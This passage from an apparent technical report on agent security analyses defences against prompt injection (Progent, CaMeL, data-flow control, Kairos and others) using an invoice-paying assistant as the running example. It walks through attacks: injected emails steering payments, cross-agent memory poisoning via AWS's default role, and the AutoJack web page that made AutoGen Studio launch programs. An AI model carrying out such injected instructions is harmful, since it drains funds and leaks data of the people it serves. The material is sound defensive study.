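Next, the company restricts the pay tool's arguments, so that it accepts only accounts in the register and at most $10,000 per payment. The attacker's account now receives nothing. But 50 payments of $10,000 to suppliers still empty the main account, because a rule that applies to one call at a time can't limit the total. The company would have to ask the suppliers for the money back.

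Permission can also depend on the task and on where data came from. The harness accepts only the numbers of the 40 invoices due this week, each once. It takes the account from the register and the amount from the purchase order, and ignores any account or amount given in the email. At worst, the assistant pays the $120,000 that the company already expected to pay, perhaps including some for goods that never arrived.

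All these limits depend on the harness working correctly. An attacker who runs code inside it, as LangGraph's checkpoint flaws allowed, can skip the checks and use the bank credentials directly. So the company asks its bank for credentials that allow payments only to the 200 registered suppliers, only from the main account, and only up to $150,000 a week. It also lets the server connect only to the bank, the mail server and the model's provider.

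| Limits in force | Most the attacker can pay out by controlling the model | Most that reaches the attacker's account that way | Most the attacker can pay out by running code in the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Four tools | $500,000 | $500,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Also registered accounts and $10,000 per payment | $500,000 | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| Also this week's invoices, once each, with trusted account and amount | $120,000 | $0 | $2,000,000 |
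| Also restricted bank credentials and network | $120,000 | $0 | $150,000 |

The measures in the last row limit the damage even if every check in the harness fails. Network limits protect data less well than the bank's limits protect money, because the assistant needs to send email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits outgoing mail, an injected prompt can still send sensitive data in a plausible email.

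### Agent God Mode: a default role that reached every agent

Agents can receive broad credentials by default. Amazon's starter toolkit for AgentCore, its service for running agents, sets up a new agent with one command. This setup includes a role, the set of cloud permissions the agent runs under. Unit 42 found that these permissions covered the whole AWS account instead of just that agent, and called the problem Agent God Mode. The researcher Ori Hadad published the findings on April 8, 2026, according to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*.

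An agent with the default role could read and change the memory of every other agent in the account, invoke those agents, and download their container images, which contain their code. It could also run code in every code interpreter. The interpreters have their own roles, so an agent with few permissions could gain more by running code in an interpreter that has them.

To open another agent's memory, an attacker also needed its identifier, which includes random characters. Unit 42 found the identifier in a file inside the target's container image, which the default role allowed any agent to download. An attacker who had taken over one agent could therefore download a second agent's image, find the identifier, and steal or poison that agent's memory.

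If the invoice assistant shared an account with a chatbot that answers questions about office hours, a flaw in the chatbot could put a false bank account into the assistant's notes. Neither agent's tool list would show this connection. The attacker would first need enough control of one agent to use its role, and an ordinary injected sentence doesn't give that much control. But taking over one agent should not let an attacker affect every other agent.

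Unit 42 reported the problem on November 17, 2025. In response, AWS changed its documentation, which now warns that the default roles are for development and testing. AWS told the researchers that the roles "should never be used in a production system". Customers have to write a narrower role themselves. AWS now directs toolkit users to a newer command-line tool, according to its *Runtime Permissions*.

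### Progent: rules that an agent cannot loosen by itself

Writing a narrow policy by hand is practical for an assistant that does the same job every week, but much harder for a general assistant, whose needs change with each request. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) have a language model write the policy for each task and use ordinary code to enforce it.

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments, such as a maximum value, membership of a list or a text pattern. For the invoice assistant, a policy might look like this:

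```
forbid pay         when amount > 10000
allow  pay         when account is in [registered accounts]
allow  open_email  when sender is in [supplier addresses]
```

Progent checks the forbid rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, the agent then receives an error message with the reason for the block and a reminder of the user's task, so it can try something else. A rule can instead tell Progent to stop the run or prompt the user.

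Organisations, developers and users can write permanent rules, which are ranked so that a lower-ranked rule can't override a higher-ranked one. The model writes the other rules, generating the starting policy from the user's request and the list of tools before the agent has read any outside data.

The agent may then learn something that the policy should reflect. After each tool call, a model decides whether the policy might need an update, without seeing the call's result. If so, a model reads the result and proposes a new policy. At this point a hostile email could influence the proposal, so Progent compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver, a program that can prove whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions. Let A(P) be the set of tool calls that policy P allows:

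```
if A(new) is a subset of A(old):  apply the new policy     # narrowing
otherwise:                        ask for approval         # expansion
```

Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. The table follows their example, in which a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice.

| What happens | What Progent does |
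|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Allows only a search for that email |
| The email asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack | Asks for approval to add tools that read mail, look up the Slack name and post to Slack |
| The agent looks up the Slack name, alice | Narrows the Slack rule to that recipient automatically |
| One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider | Keeps the policy, or asks for approval if the model proposes adding email |
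| The agent tries to forward the inbox | Blocks the call, because no rule allows sending email |
| The agent posts the summary to alice | Allows it |

The approval for the Slack tools is the weak point. The reason for granting them came from an email, as did the reason for forwarding the inbox. The solver can determine that both requests add permissions, but not which one the user would want. Someone has to judge that, and the guarantee is lost if they approve every request.

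Narrowing can also go wrong, although it never adds a permission. If the policy allowed posts to anyone, a hostile message could lead the model to narrow the permitted recipients to the attacker alone. The solver would accept this because the attacker was already a permitted recipient.

### CaMeL: a plan written before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, published in 2025 by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, prevents outside text from changing an agent's plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A planning model receives the user's request but no untrusted data, and writes the whole plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes the tool calls.

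When a step needs a model to process outside text, the interpreter calls a second model that has no tools. This model might read an email and return a name or a date. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable and never passes the email to the planning model.

For the request "pay the latest invoice from Northside Paper", the plan might be:

```
email   = latest_email(from = "Northside Paper")
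invoice = second_model("find the account and amount", email)
pay(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
```

The email might also contain an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. Even if this misleads the second model, that model can only return an account and an amount. The program has no step that forwards mail, so CaMeL prevents the forwarding without having to detect the attack.

The attacker could instead put a false account number in the email, so that the plan runs as written but with the wrong data. To stop this, the interpreter labels every value with its source and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the tool, the arguments and their labels. A policy for payments could refuse any account number that came from an email, but this would block genuine numbers as well as false ones.

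The developer therefore has to give the planner a trusted source for the account:

```
supplier = look_up("Northside Paper")        # from the register
pay(supplier.account, invoice.amount)        # the amount still comes from the email
```

A sample policy in *CaMeLoT* forbids a payment if either the recipient or the amount is tainted, meaning it came from an untrusted source. The new plan would also fail under that rule until the assistant took the amount from a purchase order. The labels on readers restrict where data can go, so they could stop the assistant from emailing payroll figures to anyone who is not a permitted reader.

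CaMeL checks each tool call just before it runs, so a long run can fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues also check the complete plan before anything runs. Their system maps every route the program could take, then uses a model checker to search the map for routes that break a rule. The rules can cover the whole run, for example that an approval must come before every payment or that the agent must eventually close each ticket it opens. If a route breaks a rule, the planner receives that route as a counterexample and tries to repair the plan. The map simplifies loops, so the check sometimes rejects a safe plan.

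### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers commonly test such systems on AgentDojo, a simulated office with tools for email and files, banking, travel booking and Slack. The original version, *AgentDojo* (2024), has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal. Later versions have more than 900 such combinations. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that the benchmark hides the attacks in places like the body of an email. Fixed code then checks the outcome, such as whether the money moved.

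In the latest version of their paper, Shi and colleagues report that Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% with GPT-4o, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Progent also helped models that already resisted most attacks, for example reducing attack success from 6.8% to 0.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.

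These results come from a setting that approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. This switched off monotonic confinement, so the low attack success came from the model writing good policies. A starting policy that never changed already reduced attack success to 2.5%. Rejecting all expansions gave the best security of the automatic settings, and careful human review reduced attack success to zero. But the researchers assumed that the reviewers had strong security awareness, which many users lack.

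Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so approvals would have been rare. Almost all of AgentDojo's tasks are predictable from the user's request, so real work that is less predictable could require many more approvals.

CaMeL is stricter than Progent and completes fewer tasks. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) report that CaMeL let none of the 629 attacks succeed but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Progent let 24 attacks succeed and completed 59 tasks. In their main test, which used GPT-4o-mini, an undefended agent let 198 attacks succeed and completed 68 tasks. Their attack success rate for Progent, 3.8%, is higher than the 1.0% reported by its developers, Shi and colleagues. Differences in models or policies could explain the gap, and Shi and colleagues also excluded two of the benchmark's attack goals.

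Stronger models may lose less, as they did when Peters-Gill and colleagues protected teams of agents with CaMeL.

### Tasks that the agent discovers as it goes

CaMeL's planner has to set out the steps before the agent reads anything. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDyn* that the AgentDojo benchmark doesn't show how restrictive this is, because only six of its 97 tasks require a change of plan. In one of the others, the agent is asked to pay a bill stored in a named file, and it can tell from the request alone that it will read the file and then send money.

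Their own benchmark, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, all of which require the agent to plan as it goes. For example, an online shop may ask the agent to log in and then send it a code by email. The agent has to follow these outside instructions but ignore an attack in an advertisement on the same site. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's, and the agent has more tools to choose from.

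| Model | Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 53% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | Progent | 7% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 52% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Progent | 25% | 2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | None | 60% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Progent | 13% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

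CaMeL's perfect security score here is weak evidence that it stops attacks, because an agent that can't complete any of its tasks is also unlikely to carry out an attacker's instructions. Progent can change its policy during a run, but the model often assigned the wrong permissions when it had more tools to choose from. These mistakes accumulated until the policy blocked almost every useful tool.

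Li and colleagues made the test harsher than normal use by telling the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation. In practice, a blocked agent could ask someone. They also chose older models because newer ones have probably seen the standard attack in training. Even so, the results are strong evidence against using a fixed plan for open-ended work. They are much weaker evidence against using one for the invoice assistant, whose steps are the same every week.

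### Data-flow control: checking where each value came from

CaMeL combines a fixed plan with labels on data, but a harness can track the origin of data without fixing the plan. *Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) does this with data-flow control, a method from database research. Its harness stores every prompt, tool input and tool result as a row in a table. When the model outputs a tool call, the harness treats it as a new row and checks which earlier rows its values came from.

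In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to buy the same shirt as last time. The agent finds the shirt in the order history, adds it to the cart, and opens an email to get a verification code for the checkout. The email contains an advertisement telling it to buy diet pills as well. Both purchases use the same tool with a valid product number, so a rule about tools and values could easily allow both. The policy instead requires the product number to come from the matching row of the order history, so it blocks the diet pills.

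When a call fails, the harness tells the agent which condition the call broke and where acceptable values can come from. On AgentDyn with Qwen3 235B, this feedback raised task completion by 6.5 percentage points compared with no defence. A generic warning lowered it by 10.5 points, and ending the run at the first violation lowered it by 36.2. Attack success was close to zero in all three versions.

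With specific feedback, the agent completed 61% of tasks and no attack succeeded. With each of nine other defences, including Progent and CaMeL, either the agent completed few tasks or many attacks succeeded. Across four benchmarks and five models, the average attack success rate was 30% to 74% without the system and 0.2% to 14% with it.

The comparison somewhat favours the new system because its policies were written with more help. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote them from examples the researchers had corrected by hand, and the researchers checked policies against the benchmark's requirements. Some policies were still too strict, so one model completed fewer AgentDojo tasks. The system also doesn't rely entirely on fixed rules. When one document contained both the information the agent needed and the attack, the system could not separate them by origin, so another model had to look for instructions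 in the text.

### SafeHarness, SecureClaw and Kairos

In SafeHarness, Lin and colleagues label content with its source and a trust level. They also sort tools into five risk tiers, from read-only to destructive, and give each tool a token that limits how long and how many times it can be used. The limit on uses would cap total payments in the invoice calculation, where a cap on single payments did not. With five uses of at most $10,000 each, the attacker could pay out $50,000 instead of $500,000.

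SafeHarness also reduces the agent's permissions when it detects an attack, first for destructive tools and then for network access. It restores them after a run of safe actions. If an attack appears to have already influenced the agent, SafeHarness rolls files and memory back to an earlier checkpoint, though this can't reverse a payment.

For a simple agent on DeepSeek-V3.2, attack success fell from 49.2% to 26.4%. Safety instructions in the prompt reduced it to 38.7% on their own, which is almost half of the improvement. A rate of 26.4% is still too high for an agent that handles money. This rate isn't directly comparable with the AgentDojo results, because Lin and colleagues used simulated tools, different attacks, and a language model to judge the outcomes.

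SecureClaw keeps sensitive data away from the model. In an example from Ma and Schmid, an agent has to send an invoice to a manager for approval. The agent receives only a short summary and a reference number, while a trusted store keeps the invoice. When the agent proposes to send the invoice, a policy approves one exact request, including the recipient and the version of the invoice. A separate program checks this approval, retrieves the invoice and sends it. Changing the recipient afterwards makes the approval invalid. On AgentDojo, SecureClaw reduced the attack success rate from 31.5% to 0.6% and the share of ordinary tasks completed from 70.1% to 60.8%.

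All these systems work only if the harness supports them, and most check only declared tool calls. If a coding agent writes a script and runs it, a policy on tool calls may cover the command that starts the script but not what the script does. *Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs the whole agent in a virtual machine and checks every file change and network request that leaves it. This also works for closed-source agents, which only the vendor can modify.

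Kairos can postpone the decision whether to block an action. For example, a setup guide may tell a coding agent to install a hook, a script that runs whenever the developer saves a version of the code. Many legitimate projects use hooks, so blocking the installation would disrupt legitimate work. Kairos applies the change to a temporary copy and lets the agent continue. If the hook later tries to send out a private key, Kairos blocks the request and discards the hook. A payment is harder to postpone, especially if the agent needs the bank's reply before it can continue.

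On AgentDojo, Kairos cut attack success from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, compared with 82.7% without protection. When Hempel and colleagues made Kairos refuse everything that the written policy did not clearly permit, the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks and was no safer. The policy left many legitimate actions undecided, so a language model or a person has to judge them, and an attacker may be able to mislead either.

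### Policies that are wrong and permitted actions that do harm

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, which people find hard to write. It adds that a hostile tool result could loosen the policy through an update. Progent now requires approval for any update that adds permissions, but this answers the second objection only if the approver rejects harmful updates.

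On ASB, most of the attacks that got past Progent's model-written policies used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues think people would also struggle to tell these tools apart without knowing which to trust. Their handwritten policies, which used that knowledge, stopped every attack. For an agent whose tasks rarely change, it makes sense to have a model draft the policy once and a person correct it.

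A correct policy may still permit a harmful action, because attacks often need the same tools as the task. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a test that inserted AgentDojo's malicious tool calls directly, so the model's resistance played little part. In 14 of the cases it analysed (78%), the attack used the same type of action as the user's task. A policy that lets an agent message colleagues may therefore also let it message an attacker, unless the policy includes checks on the recipient and on where the address came from.

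Even that may not be enough if the attack consists only of false data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) compares such attacks with ordinary injected instructions. The instructions succeeded only 0.2% of the time against an undefended agent, apparently because the model had learned to resist them. False data succeeded 23.1% of the time even against CaMeL with its normal policies. Stricter policies reduced this to zero, but according to the paper, complete policies are much harder to define for real systems.

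Some false data remains harmful under any practical policy. Two of AgentDojo's attacks lead the agent to recommend one legitimate hotel over another. Shi and colleagues left these out of their tests because the agent needs no extra permission to make a bad recommendation. Likewise, a supplier could persuade the invoice assistant to pay a genuine invoice before the goods arrive. The payment would pass every check on the account and amount, so the company would need a record of deliveries to catch it.

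### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

One rule of thumb helps developers find dangerous combinations before they write any policy. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, published by the software developer Simon Willison on June 16, 2025, warns against combining private data, untrusted content and external communication. An agent with all three can leak the private data, and removing any one of them prevents the leak.

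The trifecta concerns stolen data. An agent that deletes files or pays the wrong supplier can do serious harm without leaking anything. Meta published a broader rule in October 2025, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), and illustrated it with an assistant that reads and answers email. Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security* lists its three properties:

- processing untrustworthy inputs
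- access to sensitive systems or private data
- changing state or communicating externally

An agent should have no more than two of these in one session. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions. The invoice assistant reads strangers' emails, has access to the company's bank account and makes payments, so it needs supervision under this rule.

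The company might try to comply by having one session read the emails and save the invoice details, and another make the payments without reading any mail. This is safer only if the second session treats the saved details as untrusted. Otherwise a false account number can pass from one session to the next, as false memories did in Claude Code and ElizaOS.

The diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) goes too far in labeling every combination of two properties "Safe". An agent with no private data that reads web pages and posts publicly could still publish an attacker's message under the company's name. In the text, the rule is described only as avoiding the "highest impact consequences" of prompt injection. Neither rule distinguishes between narrow and broad permissions. A tool that can pay only this week's invoices and one that can empty the account both count as changing state.

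### What mainstream harnesses use

Mainstream harnesses show little sign so far of having adopted task-specific policies like those of Progent and CaMeL. Progent is probably the easier of the two to add. Shi and colleagues provide an add-on for LangChain, a wrapper for OpenAI's Agents SDK, and a proxy for agents whose code the user can't change. In their tests with real frameworks, the attack success rate fell to around 1%. But calls to tools built into the agent itself don't pass through the proxy, and for a coding agent those tools may include the shell.

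Sandboxes are more common but often optional. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta blast radius reduction in AI agent deployments* reports that OpenClaw can run tool calls in a separate container for each session, but the user has to switch this on. OpenClaw's documentation describes the container as "not a perfect security boundary".

Anthropic uses a different kind of control in Claude Code's auto mode, where a classifier reviews the agent's actions. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that auto mode became the default for the Pro, Max and Team plans in 2026. The classifier doesn't need a policy for each task, so it interferes less with open-ended work. But it can misjudge whether an action is acceptable, as Anthropic's own test showed, whereas a payment tool that accepts only registered accounts refuses the attacker's account every time.

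## AutoGen Studio: a web page that started programs on the host

A policy on tool calls can block an agent from opening a web page, but it can't control the page's scripts once a browser has loaded them. In June 2026, Microsoft's security researchers published AutoJack, an attack in which such a script started programs on a developer's computer, even though the agent that opened the page had no tool for starting programs. Unlike the false error messages that redirected AutoGen's orchestrators, the script worked without misleading a model.

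### From a summary request to a running program

The attack needs AutoGen Studio and a web-browsing agent on the same computer. AutoGen Studio is a graphical interface where developers assemble AutoGen agents, attach tools and try them out. It runs as a small web server on the developer's machine, at the address localhost. Microsoft built a simple browsing agent that takes a web address from the user, opens the page in a browser with no visible window and summarises the content.

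The attack then runs as follows:

1. The agent opens a page that the attacker controls. The user may have supplied the link, or injected text on another page may have led the agent there.
2. The browser runs the page's script, as it would on any other site.
3. The script opens a WebSocket (a connection that stays open for messages in both directions) to AutoGen Studio on the same machine. The request contains the name of a program and its arguments.
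4. AutoGen Studio starts that program under its own user account, normally the developer's.

The demonstration started the Windows calculator, but an attacker could have started any other program that the account could run. Microsoft reported no real attacks.

Once the agent has opened the page, the model has no further role in the attack, much as in the CoreBreak flaws. TechRadar's *Microsoft warns AI agents are being 'AutoJack'-ed to deliver RCE payloads* is therefore misleading when it describes the agent as being told to download and run malicious code. Microsoft acknowledges that its injection filter may catch the text that lures an agent to the page but can't stop the script.

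### Three missing checks

The script was contacting the part of AutoGen Studio that manages MCP servers, the outside tools an agent can use. Three checks should have protected it:

```
when a WebSocket request for an MCP server arrives:
    check which site it came from     # did not stop the hostile page
    check the user's login            # skipped for this path
    check the program it names        # no such check
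    start the program with the arguments in the request
```

AutoGen Studio was supposed to accept these connections only from pages on the same machine. Black Hills Information Security's *Can’t Stop, Won’t Stop Hijacking (CSWSH) WebSockets* explains that browsers let a page on any site open a WebSocket to any address, so the server has to check where a connection comes from. It can use the Origin header, which the browser adds to the request to identify the page's site. Microsoft lists two permitted origins, both local, and writes that this list blocks a person's browser on a hostile site but not a browser that an agent runs on the same machine.

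Switching on logins in AutoGen Studio protected all of the application except the MCP path. AutoGen Studio normally checks logins in middleware, code that every request passes through before it reaches the function that handles it. The middleware skipped WebSocket paths, including the MCP path, because their handlers were supposed to check the login themselves. This was reasonable because a script in a web page can't add a login header to a WebSocket request, as *WebSocket Authentication* explains, so developers often put a login token in the address instead. When Microsoft introduced logins in AutoGen Studio, it wrote in its notes that WebSocket connections required such a token, but nobody added the check to the MCP handler.

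Finally, AutoGen Studio didn't check that the program it started was an MCP server, so a request could make it start a calculator or a command shell instead. Starting programs is a normal part of using MCP. According to Microsoft's *autogen_ext.tools.mcp*, AutoGen can connect over HTTP to servers that are already running elsewhere, but it has to start a local server itself, using a command and a list of arguments. AutoGen Studio's mistake was to take both from the incoming request.

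### Why did the origin label pass?

Microsoft's account of the origin check doesn't fit the way browsers normally work. A browser labels a connection with the address of the site that served the page, regardless of which computer the browser is running on. Praetorian's *Cross-Site WebSocket Hijacking (CSWSH)* includes a sample request in which the victim's browser labels the connection with the malicious site's address. The agent's browser should have done the same, and AutoGen Studio should have found that the attacker's address was not on its list.

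Microsoft correctly writes that the origin is whatever site the agent navigated to, but then writes that the request "carries an Origin that satisfies the allowlist", without explaining how both can be true. The Hacker News (2026) repeats the claim that anything the agent loads inherits the machine's local identity, and doesn't explain the Origin either.

Probably no code compared the label with the list on this path. The handler that Microsoft prints reads the program's details from the request and starts the program without checking the label, though the printed version may be shortened. Microsoft also classifies the weakness as *missing* origin validation. An exact comparison would normally have rejected even AutoGen Studio's own pages, because their label includes a port number and the entries in the list do not. The list may have come from a setting for ordinary web requests. FastAPI,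 the web framework underneath AutoGen Studio, has a standard setting of this kind, which does not apply to WebSockets.

Alternatively, the researchers may have served the hostile page from their own test machine, which would have given it a local label. They describe a "controlled local proof of concept", although they give the page an outside address in the text.

If nothing checked the label, the attack may not have needed an agent. A developer who visited the hostile page in an ordinary browser while AutoGen Studio was running could have been attacked the same way, unless the browser blocked connections to local services. Keeping browsing agents off the machine would then have only partly solved the problem.

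Microsoft's broader point does hold for an agent that runs code, because such an agent can contact a local service without a browser to add an accurate Origin header. WebdriverIO, a browser-automation project with its own local MCP server, documents that its list of permitted origins does not apply to programs that send no Origin header.

### How the two fixes break the chain

The maintainers made two changes to harden AutoGen Studio on March 11, 2026, according to Microsoft's commit history. The researchers published the attack about three months later.

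The first separates choosing a program from opening the WebSocket:

```
ordinary web request:
    store the program and arguments under a unique session ID

WebSocket request:
    refuse if the session ID is unknown
    take the stored entry out, so that it works only once
    start the stored program
```

A hostile page can still open a WebSocket to AutoGen Studio, but AutoGen Studio ignores any program the page specifies. Vercel's fix for its sandbox relay is similar, since the relay also accepts only requests that match a record on the server.

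Microsoft doesn't discuss whether the hostile page could also send the ordinary request and store its own program. The browser should make this attack difficult. Its same-origin policy doesn't cover WebSockets, but it normally stops a script from reading another site's reply to an ordinary request. If AutoGen Studio generates the session ID and returns it in that reply, the hostile page can't read it.

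The second change removed the MCP path from the list of login exceptions. If the developer has switched on logins, AutoGen Studio now rejects the hostile page's request because it has no valid token. But logins are off by default, and the change has no effect without them. An agent that runs code could presumably still send both requests itself, since the same-origin policy restricts only browsers.

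Both changes restrict who can choose the program that AutoGen Studio starts, which is enough to stop AutoJack as Microsoft demonstrated it, but neither limits which programs it can start. Two weeks later, according to Microsoft's list of changes, the maintainers also restricted which Python components the software loads by name, which addresses a different way of running code.

### Which versions contained the flaw

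Microsoft states that the vulnerable code "was never included in a Python Package Index (PyPI) release". PyPI is the public repository from which pip, Python's installer, downloads packages. The researchers had inspected version 0.4.2.2, the current stable release, and did not find the MCP path in any of its 55 Python files.

The statement is true of the stable release but not of everything on PyPI. The Hacker News downloaded two pre-release builds from PyPI, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2, and found that both contained the vulnerable handler, which took the command from the request without checking who had sent it. Pip ignores pre-releases unless the user asks for them or names the exact version, so ordinary installations were not exposed. People were exposed if they had deliberately installed one of these builds or had built AutoGen Studio from the GitHub source before the fix.

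Microsoft's post is also inconsistent on this point. It quotes the login exception for the MCP path as part of "the version on PyPI", but later reports that the path does not appear in the PyPI version. The researchers may have copied the first passage from a pre-release without realising it.

Probably few people were exposed. The *autogenstudio* statistics page on pepy.tech lists the eight most downloaded versions over three months, and the eighth has about 1,700 downloads. Neither pre-release is on the list, so each presumably had fewer. These totals include downloads by automated systems, so the number of people was probably lower still. But the flaw went unfixed for more than seven months after the second pre-release appeared on July 23, 2025.

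The remaining vulnerable copies are hard to find and update. In June 2026, PyPI still offered both pre-releases and had no fixed build, so their users had to get the corrected code from GitHub. People who build from source can't tell from the version number whether they have the fix, because it had been 0.7.2 since August 2025 and the maintainers did not change it when they fixed the flaw.

Microsoft's *AutoGen Studio* describes the software as a research prototype that is not meant for production and lacks many security features. That warning would be a good defence of the maintainers if someone had put AutoGen Studio on a public server. It is a weaker defence in the case of AutoJack, which attacks a developer using the prototype as intended, on a computer that may well hold source code and passwords.

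### Actions that no tool list shows

The summarising agent's declared actions were all of one kind, opening a page. Its reachable actions also included everything the page could set in motion:

```
declared actions:   open(address)

reachable actions:  open(address)
                    + requests that the page's script can send
                    + whatever the services receiving them will do
```

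One of those services could start any program, so the agent's action space was far larger than its tool list showed. Calling the tool that opened addresses with one particular address as its argument amounted to running a command, even though the call looked like a request to read something. The developer could have reviewed every tool the agent had and found none that started programs.

To stop an attack like AutoJack, the browser or the network around it has to refuse connections to local services. Checking the page's address before the agent opened it would not have helped much. CrewAI's web tools now refuse internal addresses, but the hostile page was on the public internet, and only its script contacted localhost. A Progent policy would have had the same limitation. CaMeL's fixed plan would not have blocked the attack either if the user had asked for a summary of that page, since opening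 it would have been part of the plan.

The invoice assistant could have the same problem. Some suppliers might send a link to an online invoice, which the assistant opens in a full browser. If the server also runs a database administration page that requires no password because only local users can reach it, a script in the invoice might be able to reach that page too. Even if the company has limited the pay tool to registered suppliers, the script could try to change the supplier register.

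To find such actions, a developer has to look beyond the agent's configuration and list the services its browser can contact and what each will do without a login. The list can change whenever someone installs another tool on the machine. Microsoft expects to find the same pattern in other agent software, wherever a powerful local service relies on being local for its security and an agent on the same machine browses the open web.

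### Separate machines, separate accounts and logins for local services

The simplest remedy is to run the browsing agent and AutoGen Studio on separate machines, or in separate containers or virtual machines. Each normally has its own localhost, so the script's request to localhost would not reach AutoGen Studio. The agent's access to the rest of the network also has to be restricted, because in Unit 42's investment assistant, code inside a container could still reach the cloud provider's metadata service. Microsoft also recommends a firewall rule that stops other computers from contacting AutoGen Studio. The rule is sensible, but it would not have blocked AutoJack, whose request came from the same computer.

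Running AutoGen Studio under a low-privilege account would have limited the damage in AutoJack, because AutoGen Studio started the attacker's program with its own permissions. Microsoft recommends this and, separately, running the agent under a different user from the developer. Restricting only the agent's account would have changed little, because a program on an ordinary computer can usually connect to a local service whichever user it runs under.

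Local services should also require a login, even from programs on the same machine. The MCP Inspector, a tool for testing MCP servers, uses an access token for its web interface and has a setting for permitted origins, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation. A login stored in a browser cookie is not enough, because the browser may attach the cookie to requests triggered by a hostile page. GitLab's *@grackle-ai/server has Missing WebSocket Origin Header Validation* (2026) describes this problem in another local agent server, which checked the user's login but not the origin. A page that could use the login session might have been able to read the output of the user's tasks. An agent's browser might hold such a cookie if it shared the developer's profile, but a fresh profile would not contain one.

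Microsoft suggests placing AutoGen Studio behind a proxy that authenticates requests to every path, so that a handler missing its own check is still protected. It also advises developers to list the programs that may run as MCP servers. A list of program names alone would be weak because it leaves the arguments unrestricted, as command lists in coding agents do. It would be safer for the developer to save each server's program and arguments in advance and let a request contain only the name of a saved server.

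## Computer-use agents: when the action space is the whole screen

The browsing agent in AutoJack could only open pages. A computer-use agent can also click, type and scroll in whatever the screen shows, so it has roughly the same controls as a human user. OpenAI trained Operator, an early example, to look at the screen and use a cursor and keyboard, according to its *Operator System Card*. An agent like this can work in almost any program, but a list of its tools is a very poor guide to what it might do.

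### A click has no fixed meaning

The agent loop is the familiar one, except that the model receives a picture and outputs mouse and keyboard actions:

```
repeat:
    image  = screenshot()
    output = model(user's request, earlier steps, image)
    if output contains no action: stop
    perform(output)            # e.g. click(960, 540) or type("4000")
```

The harness offers only a few actions, such as clicking, typing, pressing a key and scrolling. A click takes an x and a y coordinate, so on a screen of 1920 by 1080 pixels it can land on any of 2,073,600 positions.

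The number of positions is not the real problem. A button of 200 by 50 pixels covers 10,000 of them, and a click on any of these does the same thing. The problem is that one position can do quite different things at different moments:

```
effect = what the program now showing at (x, y) does when someone clicks there
```

Suppose the invoice assistant has no pay tool and uses the bank's website instead. A click in the middle of the screen might open a statement, confirm a payment or delete a supplier, depending on the page. A harness that permits clicks therefore permits all of these, while forbidding clicks would leave the assistant able only to look. A list of permitted coordinates wouldn't help, because the buttons move whenever the page changes. A scoped pay tool would limit the assistant to paying one of 40 invoices, but on the website it can do anything the bank lets a customer do,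 which may include adding a new payee.

The screen can also change after the screenshot is taken. If a dialog box opens while the model is generating its response, the click may land on a button that was not in the screenshot.

Some browser agents receive the page's underlying structure along with the image, so their harness can check that a click will land on a button labelled "Pay". This check relies on the site's owner labelling buttons honestly, since a button marked "Next" can place an order. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists ambiguous interfaces and hidden consequences among the extra risks of agents that use a graphical interface.

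The agent also inherits the user's accounts. ThaiCERT's *Chrome Extension “Claude” Poses Security Risks as Hackers Could Abuse AI* (2026) relays a warning by the security company Zenity Labs about Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. Because the extension stays logged in, Claude can reach services such as Google Drive and Slack under the user's identity. These services normally receive only the user's session, so they can't easily treat the agent's clicks differently from the user's. Every account open in the browser therefore adds to the action space, even if it is unrelated to the current task.

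### Attempts and completed attacks

In 2025 researchers built several tests of prompt injection against agents that use a browser or desktop. Four of the best known are WASP, OS-Harm, VPI-Bench and RedTeamCUA.

| Test | Design | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| WASP | Copies of GitLab and a Reddit-like forum, where the attacker is an ordinary user who can post text | Agents began to follow the injection in 16% to 86% of cases and reached the attacker's goal in 0% to 17% |
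| OS-Harm | 150 tasks on a desktop, covering misuse by the user, prompt injection and the model's own mistakes | Leading models carried out many harmful requests and followed some fairly simple injections |
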